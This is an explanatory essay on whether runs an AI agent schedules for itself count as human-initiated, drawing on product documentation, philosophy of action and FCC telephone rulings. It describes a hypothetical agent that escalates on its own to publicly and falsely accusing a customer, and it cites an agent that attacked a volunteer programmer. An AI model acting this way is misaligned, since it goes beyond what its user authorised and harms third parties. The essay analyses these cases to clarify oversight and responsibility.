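# Whether runs an AI agent scheduled for itself count as human-initiated

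## How does an AI agent come to schedule its own runs?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act on the world. The model produces text, including requests to tools, which are interfaces for reading files, sending email, running commands or posting to a website. The program carries out each request and returns the result to the model.

An AI agent works in separate stretches called runs. A trigger starts each run, and the agent works for a few seconds or a few hours and then stops. The trigger is usually a message that a person has just typed, but it can also be an outside event or a timer. For example, OpenClaw, an agent that people host themselves, can start a run when an email reaches a Gmail inbox. Timers are much older than AI agents (cron, the scheduler of the Unix operating system, dates from the 1970s), and few people would doubt that a person who sets one has started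 whatever it sets off. Many agents can now set timers too, and it is less clear whether a human started the runs that those timers trigger.

Suppose Dana, a small business owner, tells an agent to deal with Acme's overdue invoice and "follow up as needed". Her message starts an opening run, in which the agent reads the invoice, finds no payment in the accounts and sets a timer. Runs 1 to 4 each send Acme a reminder, at times the agent picks. Run 5 publicly accuses Acme of not paying. Acme had in fact paid, but the payment was in the wrong place in Dana's files. Dana's only message was the original instruction. This example is invented but plausible. In February 2026, an agent posting as MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

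### From tool call to wake-up

The plainest account of the mechanism is Docker's *Scheduler Tool*, a manual page for developers who build agents with Docker's software. During a run, the model calls a tool named `create_schedule` and supplies an instruction and a time. Near the end of Dana's opening run, the call might look like this:

`create_schedule(prompt="Check whether Acme has paid. If not, send a polite reminder.", when="in:72h")`

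The tool returns an identifier and the time at which the schedule will next fire, and the run can end.

Scheduling a run leaves a record. *Schedule tasks*, a page from Cloudflare, which hosts agents, lists the record's fields: an identifier, the time of the next execution, the name of the procedure to call and the data to pass to it. Hermes, an agent from the developer Nous Research, keeps its records in a file that the user can read and edit. Between runs, the model is inactive and doesn't track the time. In OpenClaw, for instance, the scheduler is part of the program that hosts the agent and runs outside the model.

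According to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, Hermes loads the list of jobs every 60 seconds, compares each job's next run time with the current time, and starts a fresh session for every job that is due. The scheduler itself never writes to Acme. Docker's scheduler also only passes the stored instruction to the model, which then works out what to do with its normal tools and permissions. The model receives the instruction much as if someone had typed it at that moment. Cloudflare says a scheduled task can therefore do anything that a message from a user can.

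A run that begins this way can end by setting another timer. Programmers have long written code that reschedules itself, and Cloudflare includes a sample in which each check for updates schedules the next one, whether or not the check succeeded. The next task in that sample is always the same, but a model that schedules its next run also writes the instruction for it, and can write a different one each time. If each session starts fresh, as in Hermes, run 5 receives only as much of Dana's own wording as the earlier runs passed on. If run 4 leaves behind "Acme has ignored four reminders, escalate", run 5 starts from that sentence, which the model wrote. A timer that returns to the same conversation partly avoids this, because the model can still read Dana's original message.

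Developers differ on how to treat the stored text when it arrives. OpenClaw runs timer-driven turns in a separate lane from the human's chat. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, is more careful with tasks that run on its servers. The woken session carries out the saved prompt as its assignment, but the prompt is "not live user input" and cannot serve as approval or consent for anything in the run. Anthropic's reason is that the trigger proves only that an authorised session on the user's account stored the prompt earlier. This doesn't establish whether a person or the model wrote the text.

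### Three kinds of run

Runs started by a timer can be classified by who set the time and who set the task. The blog post *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026) describes this as who holds the alarm and who holds the task list. In a user-scheduled run, the user set both, as when Dana asks the agent to send Acme a reminder every Monday at nine. In an agent-timed run, the user set the task and the agent chose the time. In an agent-chosen run, the agent chose both, in pursuit of a goal that the user gave.

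Agent-timed and agent-chosen runs are both self-scheduled, meaning that the agent created the trigger in an earlier run. Whether the agent created the trigger depends on who decided the contents of the tool call that set it, since the call looks the same in every case. If Dana dictates "every Monday at nine", the model may well make the call, but the run is still user-scheduled because Dana chose the schedule.

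Runs 1 to 4 in Dana's case are agent-timed on a fair reading, since following up on an invoice ordinarily means sending reminders. Run 5 is agent-chosen, because Dana set the goal of getting the invoice paid and the agent came up with the public accusation.

Claude Code covers most of this range with a single command, `/loop`, which runs an instruction repeatedly. The interval and the instruction are both optional, and who controls each depends on which ones the user specifies.

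| What the user types | Who fixes the time | Who fixes the task | Kind of run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `/loop 20m` with an instruction | User | User | User-scheduled |
| `/loop` with an instruction | Model | User | Agent-timed |
| `/loop` alone | Model | Model, from a built-in list | Close to agent-chosen |
| `/loop 15m` alone | User | Model, from a built-in list | Falls between the kinds |

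When the user sets a fixed interval, Claude Code converts it into a schedule and confirms it to the user. The runs may still not happen exactly when the user asked. Cron cannot cleanly express some intervals, such as "every 7 minutes", so Claude Code rounds to one that works and reports which it picked. It also starts most recurring tasks late, by up to half the interval or 30 minutes, whichever is shorter, so that many sessions don't call Anthropic's servers at the same moment.

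When no interval is set, the model ends each iteration by calling a tool named `ScheduleWakeup` to choose a delay of between one minute and one hour. It bases the delay on what it has just observed, choosing a short wait while a build is finishing, for example, or a longer one when nothing is pending. Claude Code prints the delay and the reason for it. The model can also use the tool to end the loop once the task is complete. If an iteration neither reschedules nor stops, Claude Code schedules one fallback wake-up about 20 minutes later, and it ends the loop if that iteration does not reschedule either. The fallback run is difficult for any theory of who initiated a run to classify, because Anthropic's programmers, rather than the user or the model, created its trigger in advance for all users.

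When the user supplies no instruction, Claude Code uses a built-in maintenance prompt. It tells the model to continue any unfinished work from the conversation, then tend to the current pull request (a proposed code change awaiting review), and then, if nothing else is pending, run cleanup passes such as bug hunts. The model may therefore choose both when a run happens and what to do in it. This comes close to an agent-chosen run, although the prompt rules out new initiatives beyond its list and irreversible actions that nobody has authorised. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* places `/loop` among the systems where humans set both the schedule and the task, which is right only for the first row of the table.

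Anthropic's recurring tasks, including self-paced loops, expire seven days after they are created. The task runs one final time and then deletes itself. Anthropic says this is meant to limit how long a forgotten loop can run. A user who wants more time can cancel and recreate the task, which restarts the seven days, or use a cloud task, which runs even when no session is open and the user's computer is off. Chasing an invoice over several weeks would call for a durable scheduler like the cloud task.

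A fuller version of the agent-chosen run exists in code. In August 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI was testing a "Persistent mode" for Codex, its coding agent. According to Slashdot's summary of the report, *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), an agent in this mode keeps working until someone puts it to sleep, creates follow-up tasks for itself across sessions, and uses past interactions and its knowledge of the user to decide what to do next. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* describes the instructions OpenAI published in the open-source code, which tell the agent to wake every one to three minutes while work is active and to wait longer when progress slows. Before each sleep it must note its goal, recent status, completion criteria and the time of the next check. One sentence, "Persistence does not broaden that scope," addresses the agent's authority. OpenAI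 had not switched the mode on for anyone as of early September 2026, so it was unknown how well a model would follow that sentence in practice.

### What the user has to approve

An agent in Claude Code can set a timer without asking the user for permission. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists which tools need permission in manual mode, the setting in which a person answers the prompts. Shell commands, file edits and web searches need it. `CronCreate`, which makes timers within a session, does not, and neither do `ScheduleWakeup` and `RemoteTrigger`, the tool that creates cloud tasks. Permission prompts can come later, when the woken agent tries to do something that needs approval. In auto mode, Anthropic explains, a classifier (a separate model that allows or blocks actions) decides most of these prompts instead of the user.

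When a user sets up a cloud task with the `/schedule` command, Claude asks follow-up questions about the schedule, the code repositories and the prompt before it saves anything. Anthropic does not offer that command inside a cloud session, so a scheduled cloud run cannot use it to schedule more runs.

Hermes sets a stricter limit at the same point. A user can ask in ordinary chat for a summary of the news every morning, and the agent creates the job with no separate approval. But by default, a run that the scheduler started cannot create, edit or remove jobs. Nous Research imposes this restriction to prevent runaway scheduling loops. Dana's opening run could therefore set a timer for run 1, but run 1 could not set one for run 2. The agent could get round this by creating a recurring reminder in the opening run, though it would have to choose the schedule before seeing how Acme reacted. Dana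 can lift the restriction with one line in a configuration file, after which scheduled runs can book follow-ups and adjust their own timing. Hermes also lets anyone create a job in a paused state, with a default note that it awaits the operator's approval. The operator could confirm each timer this way, but only if whoever creates the job asks for it to be paused.

The news site The Decoder reported that a 2026 update lets Codex schedule its own runs and wake up to continue long projects, "potentially across days or weeks" in OpenAI's words. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, a user can describe a task and how often it should run, and Codex drafts the prompt, picks the type of automation, and updates the automation when its scope or schedule changes. Skills, which are packaged instructions that the agent can load, can also create automations. The resulting runs are unattended and, where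 the organisation's policy permits, use an approval setting of "never". OpenAI advises users to try the prompt by hand first and review the first few outputs, but does not require either step.

Most of the hard limits in these products restrict the number of runs. Docker rejects any recurring schedule shorter than a minute, because someone who types `every:1s` instead of `every:1h` would use a lot of paid computation. The seven-day expiry and the Hermes restriction likewise stop loops from continuing or multiplying unnoticed. None of these limits would have caught run 5, because it was a single run at a reasonable interval after the previous one, and the problem was the task it was given.

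### What depends on the label

Whether run 5 counts as human-initiated matters first for permissions. Software commonly gives an action more latitude when a person has just asked for it, and it is unclear whether a self-scheduled run should get the same latitude. In Anthropic's cloud tasks, a prompt fired by a trigger cannot stand in for the user's consent, yet whatever the task does through the user's connected accounts "appears as you". If Dana's agent worked that way and posted through one of those accounts, the accusation would appear under Dana's name even though the triggered prompt did not count as Dana's approval.

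Liability depends on a similar question, whether run 5 is Dana's act. If it is, Dana has publicly accused a paying customer of not paying, and Acme can pursue Dana. If it isn't, Acme has to pursue the company that built the agent or show that Dana was careless in leaving it to run, and each of those claims needs different proof.

The label also implies a view of what kind of thing the system is. A timer that sends Dana's own text at the hour Dana chose is a tool, and nobody would ask about its intentions. In run 5, the system chose the time and the action, and wrote the accusation. Calling that run Dana's still treats the system as a tool, whereas calling it the agent's own suggests that software might bear some of the responsibility, even though it cannot pay damages or make Acme an apology that involves any sacrifice.

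## What could "human-initiated" mean?

When someone types a command and a program carries it out at once, that person caused the run, triggered it, permitted it, decided on it and could have called it off. "Human-initiated" covers all of this without strain. A self-scheduled run pulls the five apart, and each can then serve as a test of its own:

- Causal origin: the run would not have happened without an earlier human act.
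- Immediate trigger: a person's message woke the agent.
- Authorisation: a permission covers the run.
- Decision: a person settled whether to act, when, toward whom and what to do.
- Control: a person knew of the run and could have stopped it.

The trigger test appears in research on proactive agents, which act without a prompt. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026), a study of voice agents, contrasts proactive agents with an agent that acts "only in response to a user input or prompt". *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) sorts triggers into three types: a user's request, an outside event, and the agent's own review of what might need doing.

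The decision test borrows from neuroscience, where Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard proposed that an intentional action has three components: what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all. Zapparoli, Seghezzi and Paulesu (2017), in *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action in the Brain*, pooled 15 brain-imaging studies and concluded that the three are partly independent, although much of the wider data they checked this against came from people responding to cues. A decision test for agents needs a fourth component, the recipient, because the same complaint does little damage in an email to Acme and a great deal on a public page.

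On authorisation, *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) usefully separates the record of what the user has asked for from the record of what the user has permitted. The second record is a ledger of objects, purposes, actions and expiry dates, and only a verified act of consent changes it. Dana's silence after four reminders would therefore give the agent no further permission.

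| Test | User-scheduled run | Agent-timed run | Agent-chosen run | Dana's run 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal origin | Passes: the user ordered it | Passes: the user gave the task | Passes: the user gave the goal | Passes: without Dana's message there is no run 5 |
| Immediate trigger | Fails: a timer woke the agent | Fails: a timer woke the agent | Fails: a timer woke the agent | Fails: a timer woke the agent |
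| Authorisation | Passes, if the user had the right to order the task | Usually passes: the user named the task and left the time open | Depends on how much the permission to pursue the goal covers | Doubtful: "follow up" does not plainly include publishing |
| Decision | Passes: the user settled all four points | Mixed: the user settled what and toward whom, the agent settled when and often whether | Fails: the user settled only the goal | Fails: the agent settled all four points |
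| Control | Passes, if the user remembers the timer and can cancel it | Passes, if the user can see the next wake-up in time to cancel it | Passes only if the user can see the planned task too | Fails, unless Dana saw the planned accusation and could cancel it |

Causal origin classifies every run the same way, and so does immediate trigger, so neither distinguishes a Monday reminder from a public accusation. The other three do, though they don't always give the same verdict. For example, if Dana had written "do whatever it takes, including going public", run 5 would have had permission, but the agent would still have decided when to publish and what to write. If Dana schedules a message from a colleague's account without asking the colleague, Dana has decided everything, but nobody with the right to permit the message has done so.

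A user's control depends as much on the software as on the kind of run. Claude Code prints its delays, which gives an attentive user a chance to step in. Other designs do not notify the user. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines the code of companion agents, including one that instructs background runs to stop without notifying anyone if they have become obsolete. A user of that agent could not say how many runs had taken place, let alone which ones to prevent.

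### Causes and triggers

The causal origin test is too broad. Somebody built, installed and switched on every machine, so every run of every machine would count as human-initiated. The test also fails to identify the right person. Run 5 would not have happened without the programmers who wrote the scheduler or the Acme buyer whose order led to the invoice, but nobody would say that the buyer initiated an attack on Acme.

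A stricter version would count only a person whose intention caused the run. This excludes Acme's buyer, who intended nothing of the kind, but philosophers of action have known for decades that being caused by an intention isn't enough to make something an action. *Intentions* (Mylopoulos and Pacherie, 2019) retells a standard example. John means to kneel and propose marriage, but on reaching his beloved he is so overcome that his legs give way and he sinks to his knees. His intention to kneel caused the kneeling, yet he did not perform it as an action, because the intention caused it in the wrong way. Dana's wish for payment caused run 5 in much the same loose sense. The comparison is imperfect because a model selected the accusation, while nothing selected John's collapse, but if anything that makes the route from Dana's wish to the result less direct.

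The immediate-trigger test is too narrow. An alarm clock rings because a timer fired, so by this test the person who set it the night before did not start the ringing. Tang and colleagues treat the alarm clock as the clear case of a system that speaks first without taking initiative, because the user's rule had already fixed when it would ring. They draw the line at whether the system still has to choose the trigger and the action at the time.

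Delay by itself doesn't matter either. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, imagine a vehicle on Mars that responds to a driver on Earth about 14 minutes late. The driver is still steering it. A week's delay on a Monday reminder is longer, but it is the same sort of delay if the content is fixed.

The trigger test can also wrongly pass a run. Suppose Dana types "thanks" on the tenth day, which starts a run in which the agent publishes the accusation. The run passes because a person started it, though Dana had no more to do with the accusation than before. The result also depends on how the agent waits. Instead of ending its run and setting a timer, an agent could stay running and pause for 72 hours. Acme would receive the same emails at the same times, but the whole ten days would be a single run started by Dana's original message.

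An obvious fix is to check who set the timer. The alarm clock then counts as human-initiated and self-scheduled runs do not, which seems right. Many writers on agents skip this check. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, lists schedules with user requests and commands among the things that activate an agent "from outside". Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, similarly describes ordinary agent software as a shell that gives the model its starting times, objectives and stopping rules, citing a system that wakes OpenClaw agents on cron timers.

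Both descriptions fit a Monday reminder well. They only half fit run 5, because the timer was outside the model but the model had picked the time and written the instruction. Once a model can fill in the schedule, the scheduler's location reveals very little. The repaired test was attractive because setting a timer normally involves choosing something, but if that choice is what matters, the repaired test has become the decision test.

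The decision test could use Tang and colleagues' definition, which counts an action as proactive if the system introduces at least one significant element that the user's instruction doesn't entail, such as a new subgoal, a trigger time or a commitment to some outside action. The system must also have been able to stay silent, and must have chosen based on its beliefs about the user's aims and the likely consequences, with the user's benefit among its objectives. Under this definition, choosing how to word a reminder takes no initiative, but choosing to send it on day three does, so runs 1 to 4 already involve some. That seems a fair description of them, but it doesn't make them as much the agent's doing as run 5, because the definition doesn't measure how much initiative a run involves.

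### Plans made earlier

A better argument than causation for saying that Dana initiated run 5 starts from how people act on their earlier plans. Someone who decides on Monday to complain on Friday, and does so, clearly initiates Friday's complaint, even though on Monday they hadn't settled the wording or the exact hour. Perhaps Dana's instruction relates to run 5 the way Monday's decision relates to Friday's complaint.

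The philosopher Alfred Mele calls an intention to do something later a distal intention, and an intention to do something now a proximal one. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) applies the distinction to what people tell AI systems. There, a distal intent is an end state that the user wants by whatever means, such as "get Acme's invoice paid", and a proximal intent is a concrete operation, such as "send this email".

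Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, works out how one leads to the other. A distal intention leaves many details blank because the person forming it doesn't yet know the circumstances. It therefore rests on some trust in oneself to fill them in sensibly when the time comes. The proximal intention takes over the plan, fits it to the situation in front of the person, and includes the decision to start now. (A third level, motor intentions, guides the bodily movements and has no obvious counterpart in software.)

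Plans differ in how much they specify. Mylopoulos and Pacherie contrast a bare goal with what the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls an implementation intention, an if-then plan that fixes when, where and how to act. A user-scheduled run closely resembles an if-then plan, while an agent-chosen run starts from a bare goal. Ample evidence shows that if-then plans make people more likely to reach their goals, but a known weakness is that the cue can trigger the act even when something unforeseen has made it unwise. Dana's Monday reminder would go out even if Acme had paid on Sunday. An agent that checks the accounts first and chooses when to send the reminder would do better, so "human-initiated" does not necessarily mean "safer".

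In Dana's case a different system forms the later intention, which weakens the defender's argument. In Pacherie's account, the distal intention stays active after the plan is passed on, and the person uses it to supervise the action. They check that each step has worked before starting the next, watch for side effects, and change course or give up if the action starts to defeat the reasons for it. Friday's complaint belongs to the person who planned it on Monday in large part because of this supervision. On Friday that person still has Monday's reasons, including the ones nobody thought to write down.

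The agent received a sentence from Dana without the reasons behind it, and by run 5 it may have had only run 4's note to escalate. If Dana wanted the money but also wanted to keep Acme as a customer, nothing in that note would have made the agent hesitate. Dana was also trusting a model to fill in what the sentence left out, with much less basis for predicting how it would do so than people have for predicting themselves. Software can narrow this gap by returning to the original conversation or checking with Dana before doing something new, and to that extent the analogy with one person's plan improves.

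The decision test can be applied without establishing whether the agent has intentions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention for AI systems and applies the definition to language models. But the definition assumes a system that makes robustly optimal use of a causal model of its environment, and the paper leaves open how far language models fit that assumption. The *Mele Lexicon*, a glossary of Mele's terms, defines choosing as "selecting or settling on a course of action", as distinct from the deliberation before it. Dana's instruction left the course of action open, and the model settled it in this thin sense by producing its output, regardless of what, if anything, went on inside.

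A good objection is that people often hand over proximal intentions and still count as having initiated what follows. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that a train or taxi passenger plans to arrive somewhere without choosing the route or the speed. The passenger did initiate the journey. But the destination settles most of what matters to a passenger, and the means are conventional. If the taxi driver mounted the pavement to save time, the passenger would not have initiated that. Telling an agent to "get the invoice paid" leaves much more room for means that the person would have refused.

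Mecacci and Santoni de Sio themselves warn against counting a very general human plan as control. People can then seem to be in charge while holding "very loose reins", with the risk that nobody can fairly answer for the result. They require a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, both immediate and distant. They apply this standard to the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which neither the car's automated driving system nor the driver reacted to a lorry crossing the road. The car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, so it responded to his immediate intentions. It would come close to passing the control test in the table, which requires only knowledge and a way to stop. But the car did not respond to his broader intention to arrive safely. It could not detect that he was failing to supervise, so it did not slow down and pull over.

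A cancel button for run 5 would have had the same limit. Dana could have used it to prevent the accusation, but the agent would have been just as likely to plan another one.

### Does acting only when queried make a system a tool?

A related but more ambitious claim than the immediate-trigger test is that a system which acts only when someone queries it is a tool. If that is right, and if Dana's agent acts only when queried, then its runs are Dana's, just as a drilled hole is the work of the person who held the drill.

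A well-known precursor of the claim appears in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the institute had neglected a safer design, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow or ignore. In his terms, tools and agents both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent executes the action. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that a very powerful AI could too.

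So Karnofsky draws the line between reporting and executing. Queries come up only because his sketch of a tool begins with the user's input and ends with a report. By his standard, Dana's agent stopped being a tool when it sent the first reminder, and that would be true even if Dana had asked for that email a second earlier. The query-only criterion is much more lenient, since it lets a system do anything as long as somebody asked.

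Karnofsky allowed for some action without a new request. A tool could have a fixed set of safe steps for gathering data, and people could stop reviewing particular steps once experience had shown that they worked. A timer that checks whether Acme has paid easily fits this allowance, but one that publishes something does not.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that displaying a plan is not harmless if the program selects its explanations for their effect on the reader. He borrowed an example from a commenter in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check what they were approving. For example, if a program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein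 that cures cancer, no human can verify by inspection that the protein will fold as predicted.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that most ordinary software acts without consulting anyone. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders in microseconds. His observation has held up well, since the agents now on sale are designed to carry out actions. His doubts about reports apply to Dana too. If the agent had shown Dana a draft accusation together with its finding that Acme had never paid, Dana might well have approved it, because the mistake was in the finding.

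Another reply, *Tools versus agents*, applies the distinction to a request to "prevent human suffering", for which an AI might propose either killing everyone or curing every disease. A tool in Karnofsky's sense would list both plans, and a person would reject the first. This is the strongest argument for the distinction, but it depends entirely on a person reading the list before anything happens, which a query made ten days earlier does not ensure.

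Even so, one can reasonably argue that Dana's agent has only ever acted on a query, and that runs 1 to 5 are one long answer to it. The question is still the user's even if the answer takes ten days, and it shouldn't matter whether the software is paused or switched off in the meantime. Somebody else also still supplies the goal, which Shkolnikov says is true of present agent software generally, even if it can rewrite its own methods. And some self-scheduled runs do look like delayed answers. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026) describes an agent that goes dormant after a conversation, wakes itself when conditions match what the user was looking for, and otherwise stays silent. If a person asks to be told when a flight becomes cheap enough and hears three weeks later, they have received one answer to one question.

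The objection to this reading is that the criterion would exclude almost nothing, because nearly every agent received a first instruction from somebody. An agent that ran for ten years on "look after my business" would still be answering its first query, and the criterion would become the causal-origin test, which every machine passes. It would also no longer serve its purpose. Acting only when queried was reassuring because, between one output and the next, a person had a chance to look at what had happened and choose what to request. In a chain of self-scheduled runs, the model's output takes the place of that request, as when run 4 wrote the prompt for run 5.

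Dias Ferreira's way of dividing an agent's behaviour into episodes supports this side. An episode begins when an intention becomes active and ends when the agent satisfies it, suspends it or lets it go dormant. Between reminders the agent has nothing in progress, so each waking starts a new episode, and something has to determine again whether acting is warranted.

The long-answer view seems right when the query determines both what would count as an answer and when that answer is complete. The flight request does both. "Send a reminder every few days until Acme pays" nearly does, although the agent picks the days. "Follow up as needed" does neither, because the agent judges what is needed and when to stop, so run 5 fails the criterion. But excluding run 5 on these grounds means judging runs by what the query settled rather than by counting queries.

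The criterion is also a poor guide to harm. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* separates what prompts an agent to look for work from how far the agent then goes. It may prepare material, suggest something for the user to review, or act without further confirmation. If the agent had woken itself on day ten, drafted the accusation and left it for Dana to read, it would have acted without a query but still been a tool by Karnofsky's definition. It could also have harmed Acme while acting on a query, for example by publishing at once after Dana typed "sort this out today".

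## How do existing rules decide who started an automatic act?

Automatic text replies, overnight news reader refreshes and monthly gym payments all happen without anyone acting at the time. Regulators, web companies, legislators and payment networks have each had to decide whose acts these are, often because someone on the receiving end objected. Much of their reasoning also applies to an agent like Dana's, though few of them had one in mind.

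### Telephone calls

Under the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, anyone who uses an autodialler, or an artificial or prerecorded voice, to call a mobile phone needs the prior consent of the person called, except in an emergency. Text messages count as calls. Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 or their actual loss, whichever is greater, or three times that amount if the violation was wilful. The party that "makes" or "initiates" the call has to pay, but the Act defines neither word.

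The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, had to define what it means to initiate a call. In a 2013 ruling, it decided that a person initiates a call by taking "the steps necessary to physically place a telephone call". A minor role in the chain of causes isn't enough, so the FCC rejected the causal-origin test from the start. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2015) added that someone who did not physically place a call still initiates it if they were so involved in placing it that the law should treat them as its initiator. The FCC decides this from all the circumstances of the particular call, and did so for three phone apps in the 2015 order.

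YouMail sends an automatic text to people who leave its users a voicemail. The user decides whether to send these replies, which categories of caller get them, how the user's name appears and whether to add a message. The FCC held that the user initiates the texts, because YouMail "does not control the recipients, timing, or content". YouMail added a link to its own website, but the FCC thought this was too small a part of the message to matter.

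To invite friends to the TextMe app, a user taps an invite button, picks some or all of their contacts, and taps again to send. TextMe writes the invitation, which worried the FCC because it promotes the app. The FCC still found that the user initiated the invitation, since the user's choices "effectively program the cloud-based dialer".

The FCC ruled against Glide, a video messaging app, over invitation texts sent to users' contacts. One recipient complained that until July 2013 Glide had texted everyone in a user's address book unless the user opted out. Glide answered that users chose whether, when and to whom to send invitations, and could edit the wording. The FCC ruled on the scenario in which the texts go out automatically with little or no obvious control by the user. It held that Glide initiates those texts, so a user who merely failed to opt out had not sent them.

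| App | Whether to send | To whom | When | Wording | Initiator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouMail | User | User, by category of caller | On each voicemail, under the user's rule | Mostly the user | User |
| TextMe | User | User | User | TextMe | User |
| Glide, in the version the FCC ruled on | Glide | Glide | Glide | Glide | Glide |

These columns match the components of the decision test almost exactly. The rulings also show that a person can pass the test without deciding every component. TextMe's users counted as initiators even though they did not write the message. YouMail's users did not choose when the text was sent, so a user may be asleep when it goes out and still be its initiator.

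Dana's reminders are emails, which the Act doesn't cover. But suppose the agent had phoned the Acme buyer's mobile in a synthetic voice, which the FCC has treated as an artificial voice under the Act since 2024. If Dana had scheduled the call for every Monday, it would count as Dana's, much like a YouMail reply. Runs 1 to 4 are a little harder to classify. Dana decided who the agent would contact and roughly why, but left the timing to the agent, whereas YouMail's users also wrote the rule that determined when each text went out. The calls would probably still count as Dana's, because the FCC put a lot of weight on each reply being tailored to one person who was already in contact with the user.

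If run 5 had phoned Acme's customers to tell them that Acme doesn't pay its bills, the case would look much more like Glide, because Dana would have had no part in deciding whether to call, whom to call or what to say. The one real difference is that Glide's texts advertised Glide, while no developer gains anything from calls about Dana's invoice.

The FCC also had only two candidates in each case, the app's user and the company behind it. If Dana did not initiate the calls, somebody else must have, most obviously whoever physically placed them. That might be the company whose servers dialled if the agent was hosted, but it could be Dana after all if the agent was self-hosted, like OpenClaw. The FCC's wording allows the same decision by the same model to be attributed to different people depending on where the computer was, which would be a strange result.

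According to a commentary in the National Law Review, user involvement is the key to the three rulings. The commentary also describes a case the rulings leave open, in which the "user" is a company and a system sends its automatic replies in bulk. A business that let an agent chase hundreds of invoices at once would be close to that case.

Two other parts of the order bear on self-scheduled runs. The FCC describes an autodialler as equipment that can dial "without human intervention", but still looks for the person or company that initiated each call. In telephone law, a call can therefore have a human initiator even if it was dialled without human intervention. The FCC also dealt with collect calls, where the recipient pays. A person who asks for such a call, supplies the number and controls what is said is its maker, even if the service plays a recorded message while connecting it. The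 service may later ring the recipient itself to arrange billing, and the original caller's request does not automatically cover those follow-up calls. As the National Law Review explains, the FCC considered them separately and required consent for the ones to mobile phones, with an exemption for calls connected with prison inmates.

The order has less force than it once had. In 2018 a federal appeals court set aside its reading of "autodialler", though that challenge did not cover the three app rulings. On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretations of the Act. *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos?* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025) lists seven federal appeals courts that had required them to do so. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025),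 judges must now find the "best reading" of the statute themselves and give the FCC's view "appropriate respect". A judge could therefore decide that Glide's users sent the invitations, or that YouMail sent the replies. The three rulings are still the most detailed official reasoning on who starts an automatic message, but they are persuasive rather than binding.

### Web pages

A website owner can publish a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from some or all of the site's pages. The file cannot block a visitor that ignores it. The standard behind it is also vague about which visitors it covers. Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* (2024) points out that the standard describes crawlers only as "automatic clients". Readers must infer the rest from context, which mostly concerns programs that visit pages in bulk.

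An AI assistant that loads one page to answer a question is an automatic client, but a person asked for the page. Google calls such programs user-triggered fetchers and says they generally ignore robots.txt because a user requested the fetch. Its list includes Google-Agent, which agents on Google's servers use to browse the web and carry out actions for users. OpenAI says that robots.txt "may not apply" to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because a user initiated the action. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its earlier language about complying with robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026).

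The search company Perplexity agrees with Google and OpenAI. It argues in Search Engine Journal's *Perplexity Says Cloudflare Is Blocking Legitimate AI Assistants* that its assistants aren't crawlers because they fetch pages on demand. Anthropic accepts that a user initiates the requests its fetcher, Claude-User, makes, but still has it obey the site owner's instructions in robots.txt.

Neither Google's list nor OpenAI's page mentions scheduled tasks. OpenAI describes its programs as acting "either automatically or triggered by user request", and adds that ChatGPT-User does not crawl the web automatically. If an agent schedules its own fetch for a task that a user gave it a week earlier, the fetch fits both parts of that description. Perplexity's argument is harder to extend to such a fetch, because nobody is waiting for the page when the timer goes off.

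Google faced a version of this question with an older and much simpler program, which it describes in *Feedfetcher*. The program collects feeds, the files in which news sites and podcasts list their latest items. A user subscribes once through an app, and Feedfetcher then fetches the feed repeatedly, on most sites no more than once an hour on average. Google nevertheless says the requests come from "explicit action by human users". In its view, Feedfetcher acts as "a direct agent of the human user, not as a robot", and so ignores robots.txt.

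On this reasoning, one human act can count as starting an unlimited number of later fetches, and Google, not the user, picks the times. That makes Feedfetcher's visits similar to agent-timed runs. When several people subscribe to the same feed, Google fetches it once for all of them, so it would be hard to say which of them started a given visit. Google may also still be fetching a feed for someone who forgot about it years ago.

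However, Google's argument relies on Feedfetcher having little to choose. It fetches only the address a user supplied and, unlike a crawler, doesn't follow links. The comparison would hold if Dana asked the agent to watch Acme's news page and the agent chose how often to check it. If run 5 searched for places to publish a complaint, the agent would be choosing the pages too, and the comparison would fail. But Google puts Google-Agent, which can navigate the web on its own, on the same list as Feedfetcher, so the company evidently thinks a user's request covers pages the user never named. It has given no comparable explanation of how long such a request lasts.

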